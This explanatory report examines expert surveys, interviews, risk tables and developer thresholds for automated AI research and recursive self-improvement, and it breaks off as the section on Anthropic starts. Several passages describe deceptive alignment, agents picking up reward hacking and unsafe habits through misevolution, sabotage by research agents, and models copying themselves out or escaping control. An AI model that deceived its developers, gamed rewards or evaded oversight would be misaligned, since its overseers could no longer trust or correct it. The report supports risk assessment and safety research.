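Answers had changed little when AI Impacts repeated the questions with 738 researchers in 2022. The share who gave the argument about an even chance or better of being correct rose from 50% in 2016 to 54%. The median chance of a dramatic speed-up within thirty years stayed at 80%, and the median chance of vastly superhuman machines rose from 50% to 60%.

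The 2016 round also provides a rough check on the economists' growth formula. AI Impacts asked 71 respondents how much less AI would have progressed over the previous decade with half the researcher effort, and the median answer was 30% less. That implies a λ of about 0.5, since halving the effort would multiply progress by 0.5^0.5, or roughly 0.7. The implied value should be a little higher, because a slower field would have had more easy discoveries left. Davidson and Houlden used 0.6 in their model. Another 64 respondents were asked to imagine that computing costs had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, and their median answer was 50% less progress. Respondents seem to have thought that cheap computing mattered more than the number of researchers, which fits the worry that a shortage of chips would limit automated researchers.

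### Why the dates moved, and why they disagree

The surveys are better known for their dates. The table takes its sample sizes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the fourth survey, and from a journal article by Korzekwa and others on the third.

| Year of the survey | Researchers | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that every occupation can be automated |
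|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved twelve years earlier in the next survey. ChatGPT was released between those last two surveys, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of what drives disagreement about AI risk, attributes much of the change in researchers' expectations to its release.

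The two columns of dates are inconsistent. HLMI means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Such machines could also do every occupation, so HLMI shouldn't arrive before full automation, but respondents in 2024 put it 56 years earlier. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave equally odd answers about their own job.

| What machines can do | Median time until a 50% chance | Median chance within 20 years |
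|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 40 years | 10% |
| The job of an AI researcher | 50 years | 1% |
| Every occupation | 90 years | 0.01% |

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) includes the ability to do AI research, but respondents expected AI research to be automated later than HLMI. Perhaps naming a job reminds people of everything it involves more than the abstract phrase "every task" does. Whatever the reason, a forecast of human-level AI can't be used as a forecast of automated AI research, even when the same community makes both.

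The form of the question also affects the answers. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year when a given probability would be reached, and the other half for the probability by a given year. For HLMI, the first group's median answer was a 50% chance within 40 years, while the second group's median for the same period was 30%. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's few answers and combine the curves into one date. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that both steps require judgement, so the published date partly depends on the analysts' choices.

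One milestone from the 2023 survey is much closer to AI research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a combined forecast of at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could download a large language model and fine-tune it without help. A-Evolve-Training has already done a harder version of this task.

### What the respondents fear

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio reports a median of 10%, up from 5% the year before, and a mean of 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

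But the respondents were split on which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34% choosing faster, 29% the present speed and 34% slower. 83% considered it a substantial or extreme concern that AI would make false information easier to spread over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. These figures show widespread worry about AI, but they don't measure how much of it comes from recursive self-improvement, since someone could give a 10% chance of catastrophe because of engineered viruses alone.

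### Interviews with 25 researchers

Interviews show the reasoning behind such numbers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

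Field and his co-authors defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, faster and better each time, leading to exponential growth and eventually removing the need for people. This definition combines exponential growth at a steady rate with growth at an increasing rate, and an interviewee could expect one but doubt the other.

The counts below come from the paper and from Field's later summary of it in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026).

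| View | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Automated AI research is among the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 of 25 |
| It would amplify the other risks of AI | 18 of 25 |
| AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it | 17 of 25 |
| Some doubt about explosive growth or the feedback loop | 16 of 25 |
| Continued scaling will be enough to match human AI researchers | 12 of the 21 who gave a clear answer |
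| Whoever gets there first could pull permanently ahead | 6 of 25 |

At least 11 people both rated the risk among the most severe and expressed doubt about the loop, since 20 and 16 add up to 11 more than 25. A person can hold both views by doubting that the gains would compound but thinking that, if they did, it would be among the worst problems AI could cause. The most common worries don't depend on compounding. One interviewee at a non-profit said automated research "just speeds up other threat models".

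Seventeen interviewees described roughly the same path, in which AI tools first make researchers faster, then take over parts of a project while people choose the direction, and finally run whole research cycles. A professor expected companies to remove people from the process once people became the main thing slowing it down.

Interviewees disagreed mostly about whether there were any bottlenecks. Eleven mentioned compute and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that ideas were easy to produce but that it was hard to tell which were good. A PhD student said training might not fix this because most ideas are mediocre, a few are extremely valuable, and models tend to learn what is typical. Even experts with decades of experience are poor at identifying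 the most valuable ideas, so there is little good data to learn from. Chen and colleagues found the same bottleneck in the published research.

Interviewees also suggested evidence that would change their minds. One scientist at a leading company was waiting for a time horizon of 40 hours, which he thought might take another five doublings. He assumed a doubling every four months, so the horizon would reach 40 hours in the spring of 2027. Others wanted to see an AI system train a 7-billion-weight model by itself, or propose a new approach to post-training and show that it worked on a model with about 30 billion weights. A-Evolve-Training worked on a model of about that size, but within limits that people had set, so it only partly meets the last test.

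Field and colleagues write in one place that all but one interviewee accepted the possibility of autonomous improvement, but in another that two clearly dismissed it. By either count, few interviewees rejected the possibility outright.

### Why company researchers and academics disagree

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles and were less worried about an intelligence explosion. All the company researchers described regular discussions of the subject at work, encouraged by their leaders. The subject could be embarrassing at universities, where one PhD student said that people who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company scientist thought academics feared losing funding. Interviewees familiar with AI research in China and Europe also reported more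 scepticism there than in Silicon Valley.

In his later article, Field gives three explanations that interviewees offered for the difference. People who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies. Once there, they see progress before anyone else. The companies also have to impress investors, who reward bold claims, while academics answer to reviewers, who reward criticism.

Company staff's agreement adds little evidence if they believe in rapid progress mainly because believers took the jobs, but their opinion should count for more if they have seen results that academics haven't. Forecasting records partly support the second explanation. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters (people with strong records in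 predicting world events) had underestimated it even more. Company leaders were too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to eighteen months.

That record concerns how fast AI improves, though, and a person can predict the next benchmark result correctly without knowing whether the gains will compound. The companies also have a commercial reason to say they are close to automating research, because that would make them look like a good investment. However, Field reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support work on deliberately pacing automated AI development, and people don't usually promote a product by asking for restrictions. The signature count still doesn't show how many people saw the statement and declined to sign.

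### Secrecy and red lines

Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep their best research systems internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. These counts come from the body of the interview paper. Its abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of 25 expecting advanced systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use. The abstract may count some of the mixed answers, but even adding all six to the ten gives only 16, so "half of those with a clear answer" is the safer summary.

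Twelve interviewees thought a company would keep its system private because releasing it would help competitors, and ten pointed to the shortage of compute, since chips that serve customers can't run experiments at the same time. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries, in which case selling the compute to the public would be a poor use of it. Ten interviewees mentioned the need to earn money and satisfy investors as a reason to release the system. A start-up founder argued that holding a model back is expensive when a company has to raise another $20 billion every year.

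Secrecy would make government limits harder to enforce. Field and colleagues asked experts about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. Opinion was divided, and even supporters saw problems. A forecasting researcher pointed out that a precise rule, such as a score on a particular test, is easy to check but may have little to do with the danger. A vague rule such as "no autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is hard to apply, since AI already helps write AI code. Others worried about verification, or thought that a limit set early would block useful research and one set late would be useless.

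Interviewees were more supportive of transparency measures, such as compulsory reports on how much AI research had been automated, than of red lines. The size of the difference is less clear. According to the abstract, almost all favoured transparency, while the detailed results identify five people who clearly preferred it to red lines. Both could be true, since someone can support reporting without wanting it to replace red lines.

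### Smaller interview studies and the forecasting panel

Field and colleagues describe two earlier interview studies, which dealt more with how research might speed up than with the danger. Owen interviewed eight researchers about the different kinds of work in AI research and when AI would be able to do each. Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson asked five researchers what would still hold progress back if AI had fully automated that work, and where the extra AI labour would help most. Davidson also co-wrote the estimate that put r at 1.2. Thirteen interviews are useful for finding possible bottlenecks, but they can't establish how many researchers expect each one to matter.

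The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and asks them for predictions that can be checked against later events. Its 2026 survey, which opened on 20 April, included questions about METR's time horizon for software tasks at 80% success. The interviewees often mentioned METR's horizons as a sign of approaching self-improvement, although they don't measure AI research specifically. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median forecasts.

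| Group | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Year when the horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. To reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, it would have to double about every seven months. If it instead doubled every 131 days, like METR's 50% horizon, it would reach about 5.8 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours in early 2027. The median expert therefore predicted a marked slowdown in a trend that would be expected to speed up if AI research were accelerating. METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart on 8 May, while the survey was still open, so some respondents answered before seeing the latest result.

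In one question, the institute asked its experts to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose a "rapid" scenario as the best match for the state of AI. The average prediction was 23%. The institute first presented this in its report as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after a reader complained, according to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel. The two figures can differ greatly. If every expert is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, the average prediction is 25%, whatever the chance of rapid progress.

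### How far the samples can be trusted

Most people invited to these surveys don't respond. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent its fourth survey to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a response rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. If 51% of respondents see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from about 5% to 95%, depending on the views of those who didn't respond.

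The real uncertainty is probably much smaller, unless people's views strongly affect whether they reply. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that they do, because researchers who aren't worried about AI might not bother to open the survey. Korzekwa and co-authors checked for this kind of bias in the 2023 round and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is some reassurance about observable differences, but the check couldn't cover the opinions of people who never replied. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that misunderstandings have made the method look weaker than it is.

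The interview sample has a different bias. Field and his co-authors searched for people who had written about self-improvement, and found ten of their 25 interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations. They asked earlier interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them, which should have brought in some sceptics. But people who think the subject is silly are less likely to agree to an hour-long interview. Even if the 25 had been chosen at random, 20 of them sharing a view would be consistent with about 59% to 93% of all researchers sharing it.

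Company staff are also over-represented among the 25 interviewees, 11 of whom worked or had worked at a leading AI company. The AI Impacts surveys probably under-represent them, because the project finds people to survey through publication venues where these companies now publish less. Since company researchers expect faster progress, this may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results.

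The interviewers could also have influenced the answers. If an interviewee hadn't read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within a year, the interviewers described it near the start. They asked how worried interviewees were about automated AI research only after discussing it with them at length. An interviewee might have named a different risk if the interview had opened with a neutral question about AI.

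Field developed the interview themes alone. For the main categories, including how seriously each person took the risk, he and his co-authors had Claude classify the transcripts one at a time, so that the interviews wouldn't influence each other. Claude could choose "unsure", but the paper doesn't report how often a second person would have agreed with its classifications. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was also one of the companies whose staff took part. There is no sign that this affected the results, though anyone with the transcripts could easily redo the classification independently.

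Being good at machine learning also doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* finds that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that nobody has a track record in predicting human-level AI, because it hasn't happened yet. Experts can also disagree widely on an ordinary, checkable question. In a 2025 survey covered by the review, a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%.

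All these answers are also old for this field. The respondents to AI Impacts' fourth survey had not seen any model from 2025 or 2026. The interviews took place almost a year before the Hugging Face incident, and METR's study of Anthropic followed that incident, in November 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how sharply some people's warnings have changed since. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, now expects the intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all". But he and the others the article quotes belong to a small community, and two of them are married to each other, so their warnings may not be fully independent.

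### Asking whether it has already happened

Surveys are good evidence of what experts fear and expect, but much weaker evidence of how far recursive self-improvement has already come. A poll of 103 researchers, conducted by the news site Cybernews between 1 and 9 October 2026, illustrates this limitation. According to Playtech's Romanian account, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26.2% of respondents thought that recursive self-improvement already existed, 21.4% expected it within two years, and 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years. Only 2.9% thought it would never happen.

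The poll described a system that contributes to creating a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. Respondents could fairly answer that such systems exist if they had weak recursion in mind, or that they don't if they had strong recursion in mind. The 26.2% figure represents about 27 people and doesn't show which kind they meant.

Most researchers also can't see the evidence they would need. Four METR researchers had 11 weeks inside Anthropic, but outsiders have only the redacted report. Even Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder who agreed with many of METR's conclusions, said "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones. Academics who answer polls have far less information. Laboratories' surveys of their own staff draw on people closer to the evidence. *Expert Survey* (2025)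 instead scores 105 areas of safety research for importance and tractability.

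## What do impact, tractability and current level mean in a risk table?

A risk table lists dangers in rows and rates each one in several columns, so that governments, companies and funders can compare them and decide what to work on first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk management as identifying, analysing and mitigating risks, and a risk table summarises the analysis. The usual summary for recursive self-improvement is "high impact, low current level". Whether that is right depends on what each column means, who filled it in and what evidence they had.

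### Who does the rating

Some tables come from polling experts. For *Expert Survey*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) invited 515 researchers between December 2024 and March 2025 to rate areas of safety research, and 53 did. They chose the fields they knew, read a short description of each area, and rated their agreement with two statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". IAPS averaged the ratings. Polling can cover questions that no test can answer, but people may overrate the field they work in. IAPS couldn't check for this because the answers were anonymous.

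Other tables come from testing models. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models and seven risk areas. The lab compared its test results with two boundaries, a red line for unacceptable outcomes and a yellow line for early warnings. To place the lines, it considered where people would use a model, who might cause harm with it, and what abilities the harm would require.

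People also compile risk tables from published material, as LongtermWiki does. It rates the severity of self-improvement as "existential", its likelihood as 30–70% and current capability as "moderate-high", and it gives full self-improvement a C. It is a typical example of such a table but not independent evidence, because a compiler mostly repeats other people's judgements. Such entries also need a key. A likelihood of 30–70% means little without a date, and a reader who sees only the C can't tell whether it grades the chance of full self-improvement or the strength of the evidence for it.

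### Impact

Impact is the size of the harm or change an event would cause if it happened. A large asteroid strike would have an enormous impact even though it is very unlikely, so a table that ranks dangers needs a separate column for likelihood.

The column in *Expert Survey* closest to impact is "importance", which is similar but not identical. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that solving a research area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, which IAPS defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage. They were rating the value of a solution, so research on an enormous danger could score low if it would barely reduce that danger. The severe-harm threshold is also low for recursive self-improvement, because it covers both an accident that kills 200 people and a permanent loss of human control.

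Impact also depends on where a system runs and who has it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers models whose weights anyone can download. It is a joint project of Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Its estimates of how likely and how severe a harm would be take into account the deployment environment, the source of the threat, the capability that enables it, and how well society could cope. If a laboratory keeps an automated researcher on its own servers and then publishes the weights, the capability stays the same, but the environment and the possible sources of threat change.

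Tse and colleagues add that the largest open models take so much compute and expertise to run and modify that the danger of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

### Two opposite uses of "tractability"

Tractability is how far effort can achieve a stated aim. For recursive self-improvement, the aim could be to build the capability or to reduce the danger, and the meaning of a rating depends on which it is. If the aim is to build it, "high" means that researchers could probably succeed with enough work, which is bad news for anyone who fears the result. If the aim is safety, "high" means that money and effort would reduce the danger.

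The two ratings can vary independently, so a table needs both.

| | Danger is easy to reduce | Danger is hard to reduce |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability is easy to build** | Urgent, but extra safety work pays off quickly | The most dangerous case: safety work may come too late |
| **Capability is hard to build** | The least worrying case | Safety research is slow, but there may be time for it |

The estimates of r and the argument over compute bottlenecks are evidence about how easily self-improvement could take off, but not about whether reviewers could spot a research agent's sabotage.

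The top-ranked area in *Expert Survey* was forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models get bigger. One respondent worried that this research could also help people build more dangerous models, which might cancel out the safety benefit.

IAPS used only the safety meaning of tractability. It asked respondents how far they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress in an area. The answers are therefore useful to a small funder, but a government with a ten-year programme may be able to make progress on problems that are intractable at $10 million.

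The survey has no score for the danger of self-improvement as a whole, but several of its areas are defences against the harms that automated research could cause.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Ratings of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Security of weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 |
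| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 4 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Access control for model weights | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |

The experts were fairly optimistic about monitoring agents and much less so about securing the systems the agents work on. Most of these areas had only four ratings, so their exact order means little. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, which separately ranks security work by importance and cost-effectiveness, found a similar pattern. The most cost-effective priorities are shared resources, testing protocols and incident response. Many of the most important ones are among the hardest to carry out, because they require deep technical research or joint action by governments and companies.

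A developer's decisions can also change tractability. Tse and colleagues point out that a company can publish a model's weights at any time but can never take them back. If someone later finds a flaw, the fix reaches only users who choose to install it. A single "tractability" entry for the danger would therefore depend on an assumption about who holds the model.

### Current level

Current level means how much of the capability or the risk is present today. The two can change separately. A research agent might become more capable while better monitoring keeps the risk constant, or a laboratory might increase the risk by letting an unchanged agent launch training runs.

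Shanghai AI Lab rates risk in levels defined by what a developer should do. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine deployment with continuous monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should stop developing or deploying it until the risk has fallen. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the underlying framework calls for extra protection and oversight even when a model is only approaching a yellow line. It is easier to hold a developer to these levels than to a rating like "moderate-high", because anyone can ask whether the required safeguards are in place.

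The same word can still mean different things. AI developers set capability thresholds for their own models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that they differ in how they define risk tiers and thresholds and how often they test. Outsiders also don't see all the results. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing what it found, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

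### What the published tables contain

None of these tables rates recursive self-improvement on all three of impact, tractability and current level. The wiki comes closest, with entries for severity and current capability, but it lists likelihood instead of tractability. The other tables cover less than their headings suggest.

Shanghai AI Lab gave "uncontrolled AI research and development" one filled circle out of six, the lowest mark in its summary table. Autonomous cyberattack got two circles and persuasion got three. No model crossed the yellow line for uncontrolled AI research. This looks like the "low current level" rating for self-improvement.

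But the row's description concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing a different objective. Testing for this is reasonable, since the heading does say "uncontrolled". However, a low mark on such a test isn't evidence that the models were bad at AI research, because a brilliant AI researcher would also get one if it were honest. A deceptive model might get a high mark even if it couldn't do research at all.

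The laboratory's next edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), kept the row's heading but focused its tests of 13 newer models on "misevolution", in which an agent adds to its own memory and tools and picks up unsafe habits, such as a harmful shortcut that worked once. This is closer to self-improvement than the earlier test, since the agent is changing its own scaffold. Liu and colleagues found that reward hacking and the reuse of unsafe tools persisted at levels too high to ignore, and that reminding the agents to be safe gave only superficial protection. The two editions don't show whether the risk level rose, because the new summary table has no column for risk zones. Even with that column, a comparison would be unreliable because the tests changed.

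Readers can mistake a risk's absence from a table for a low rating. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of the risks they discuss in detail because they saw no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes it worse. They plan to add it if such evidence appears. The omission is therefore a judgement about open weights, not a low rating for loss of control itself.

*Expert Survey* does not rank "automated AI R&D evaluations", meaning tests of whether a model can generate research ideas, improve algorithms or advance AI by itself. The area is missing because too few respondents happened to rate it, not because they rated it as unimportant. IAPS dropped 29 of the 105 areas, including this one, because they had two or fewer ratings on either question. The other three areas in the same group, tests for weapons knowledge, deception and hacking, came second, third and fifth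 out of the 76 that remained. The area in second place had exactly three ratings on each question, so one fewer would have removed it as well.

Even a full set of ratings would have covered only research into measuring the capability, not how much of the capability exists.

### One laboratory, three levels

The choice of measure can change the current level even when everyone agrees on the facts. Consider a hypothetical laboratory that combines published figures from two real ones. Its agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, as at OpenAI in August 2026. Its models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, as in METR's study of Anthropic. People choose the research questions, assign the agents individual tasks and approve the final training run.

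The cut-offs in this table are invented, but they are the kind that a rater would have to choose.

| Measure | Low | Medium | High | This laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workdays done by AI | Under 25% | 25–75% | Over 75% | 76%, so **high** |
| Autonomy | AI does tasks that people set | AI chooses experiments within a goal that people set | AI sets the goal and approves the successor | Tasks that people set, so **low** |
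| Acceleration | Less than 1.5 times the earlier speed | 1.5 to 5 times | More than 5 times | Twice, so **medium** |

The 76% share is 3.1 agent workdays divided by a total of 4.1, which is only just enough for a high rating. If people threw away half of what the agents produced, the useful share would be 1.55 out of 2.55, or 61%, and the rating would drop to medium. An agent's workday may also be worth much more or less than a person's.

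The acceleration rating has a different weakness, since some of the extra speed may simply come from buying more chips.

Averaging the three ratings to call the laboratory "medium" would hide the most useful fact about it, that AI does most of the work but makes almost none of the decisions. It's better to choose the measure that fits the danger. For sabotage, that is the share of work, because every piece of work an agent does is a chance to corrupt something. Autonomy matters more for loss of control, and acceleration is the best guide to whether tests and laws can keep up.

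### Multiplying the ranks

Many risk tables multiply each danger's ratings to get a single score. The simplest version, the risk matrix, has likelihood along one side and impact along the other. These scores can mislead because ratings such as 1, 2 and 3 show only an order, so a danger rated 3 may be a thousand times as bad as one rated 1.

Suppose a table rates a likelihood below 10% as 1 and one from 10% to 50% as 2. It rates damage of $1 billion to $10 billion as 2 and anything above that as 3. Multiplying the two ratings gives a 9% chance of losing $100 billion a score of 3 (1 × 3) and a 12% chance of losing $2 billion a score of 4 (2 × 2). The second danger ranks higher, although the first has an expected loss of $9 billion, more than 37 times that of the second. Ratings of recursive self-improvement are especially prone to this error, because people who fear it worry about losses far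 above the $10 billion at which the top band starts.

IAPS also multiplied its averages, calling the result "promise". Access control scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, and the design of verifiable AI systems scored 3.92 and 3.33. Both products come to 13.06, so a funder looking only at the final column would see two equally promising areas, although the first is a vital problem that $10 million would make little progress on. The ranking also depends on the arbitrary choice of how to number the answers. If IAPS had numbered the same five answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, access control would have fallen from 44th place to 48th.

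Multiplying scores can also rest on a false theory of how the harm happens. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine different routes to catastrophe and object to multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors in every case. For example, people can do severe harm with a system that has very little autonomy, but a near-zero score for autonomy would bring the whole result close to zero. They also decline to give numerical scores for how often each failure might occur or how easily someone would detect it, although engineers often use such scores when they analyse possible failures.

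### Hiding the uncertainty

A single number doesn't show how uncertain it is. The top-ranked area in *Expert Survey* averaged 5 out of 5 for importance, but only three people rated it. If a fourth had answered "neutral", the average would have fallen to 4.5 and the area would have dropped from first place to joint fourth.

Averages can also hide disagreement. The design of verifiable AI systems, which tied with access control, split the experts more than any other area in the survey. The combined variance of its ratings, a measure of how far they spread out, was 2.80, compared with 0.47 for oversight of AI agents. A middling average can mean that everyone has a middling opinion, or that half the experts think the work is essential and the other half think it's hopeless. A funder might well want to pay for a small trial in the second case but not in the first.

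For recursive self-improvement, the disagreement is at least as wide. Some people expect a runaway explosion and others expect a modest speed-up, so a rater who compromised by rating its impact "medium" would choose the one level that neither side believes is right.

### Leaving out the rate of change

A table records a level at one moment, but two dangers at the same level may be changing in different directions. Suppose one capability is at half of its threshold and isn't changing, while another is at a tenth of its threshold but doubles every 131 days, the pace METR has measured for time horizons. The first would appear more pressing in the table, but the second would cross its threshold in about 14 months.

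This happened in a small way in Shanghai AI Lab's report. Hacking ability was in the green zone, but newer models were getting gradually worse safety scores for it, and that trend appears in the text but not in the summary table. A year later, in July 2026, Concordia AI launched a new version of its platform for monitoring the risks of frontier models. In August, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

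Opinion surveys also go out of date. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports a survey of the US national security community about AI. Many respondents said they'd had to revise their predictions in the previous few months. The cybersecurity incidents in which developers lost control of their models happened after the survey closed.

Adding a trend is harder than it sounds. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

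*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*)

The gap *G* widens whenever AI's capability grows faster than people's capacity to control it. The two quantities have no agreed units, so for now subtracting one from the other is only a way to think about the problem. A widening gap doesn't prove that control has failed, since the safeguards may have started with a comfortable margin, but even a gap that stays the same may already be too wide.

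A more practical remedy is a buffer, which means acting when a test result comes within a set distance of the danger level, in case the model crosses it before the next test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists buffers among the ways developers' frameworks differ. If a capability doubles every four months and the developer tests every six, the capability can almost triple between tests, so the developer should act at about a third of the dangerous level. Tse and colleagues want more cautious triggers for open-weight models in particular, since the developer can't add safeguards after release.

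### The case for using them anyway

A funder with $10 million has to rank its options whether or not it has a good table. IAPS argues that without explicit ratings, money tends to go to the best-known laboratories and the most fashionable lines of research. A written table at least lets others dispute the ratings. For example, without the description that Shanghai AI Lab printed beside its mark, readers could not have seen that the row measured deception.

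Instead of scoring risks, Sienicki and Sienicki prefer to trace each route to disaster step by step, asking what evidence supports each step and what might block it. This explains much more than a score does, and a laboratory should do it if it wants to know how a corrupted training run could get past its reviewers. But a minister can't decide from a set of causal diagrams whether to spend the next pound on the risks from research agents or from engineered viruses, and a company gets no fixed stopping point from them.

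Preset levels for stopping work are valuable because the people applying them may have strong reasons to continue. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a former researcher at a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A preset level doesn't account for context, so it will sometimes stop harmless work. But a company that wants to release a profitable model can't argue for an exception, as it might with a committee that judges each case separately.

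Several of the faults are also easy to fix. A table can show its columns without multiplying them together, give the number of raters and the spread of their answers, date each entry, and show whether the level is rising. It can also use two columns for tractability and name the measure behind the current level, since "low autonomy, November 2026" takes little more space than "low".

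## How do AI developers grade self-improvement?

Three of the largest AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, grade their own models against preset capability thresholds that they publish. Each company has at least one threshold for AI research. The companies write the thresholds, run most of the tests and announce the results. Each company's thresholds measure different things, so a model close to one company's threshold can be far from another's.

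### OpenAI: from "model autonomy" to "AI self-improvement"

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had no separate category for self-improvement. It covered the subject under "model autonomy", along with a model's ability to copy itself out of the company's control and to acquire money or computers. The category had four levels:

- Low: the model does poorly on tests of copying itself and acquiring resources.
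- Medium: it can plan and carry out a series of open-ended actions on an unfamiliar computer, but can't use this ability to improve itself, copy itself or acquire resources in realistic conditions.
- High: it can do new, open-ended machine-learning work in a developer's real code, of a kind that would be a significant step towards self-improvement.
- Critical: it can do AI research entirely by itself, for example by finding and confirming a method that gets the same result with half the compute.

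OpenAI rated GPT-4o and o1-preview Low in 2024. GPT-4o completed some of the steps needed to replicate itself, but failed the full task in all 100 attempts. In January 2025, o3-mini became the first model to reach Medium, because it was better at coding and research engineering.

A model could also reach Critical in this category by surviving and spreading online with hardly any human help, even if it was useless at AI research, so readers couldn't tell from the rating alone which danger OpenAI had found.

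In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) made "AI self-improvement" one of three tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. It placed self-replication and long-range autonomy in separate "research categories", for which OpenAI was still working out how the harm might happen and how to test for it. OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium risk levels. A model now reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also need them during development.

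OpenAI's 2025 framework rates a model High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have helped in 2024. A model is Critical if it can recursively self-improve, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. The evidence for this could be either an AI research scientist that outperforms people or a much faster pace of progress. The pace would count if a generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, took about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that speed continued for several months.

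The second sign would arrive very late, because at four weeks per generation, OpenAI would have built three or four generations of models before it could call the pace sustained. The first sign is therefore a much more useful warning, although it is harder to tell exactly when an AI research scientist has become superhuman.

### Anthropic: from an entry-level researcher to a doubling of progress

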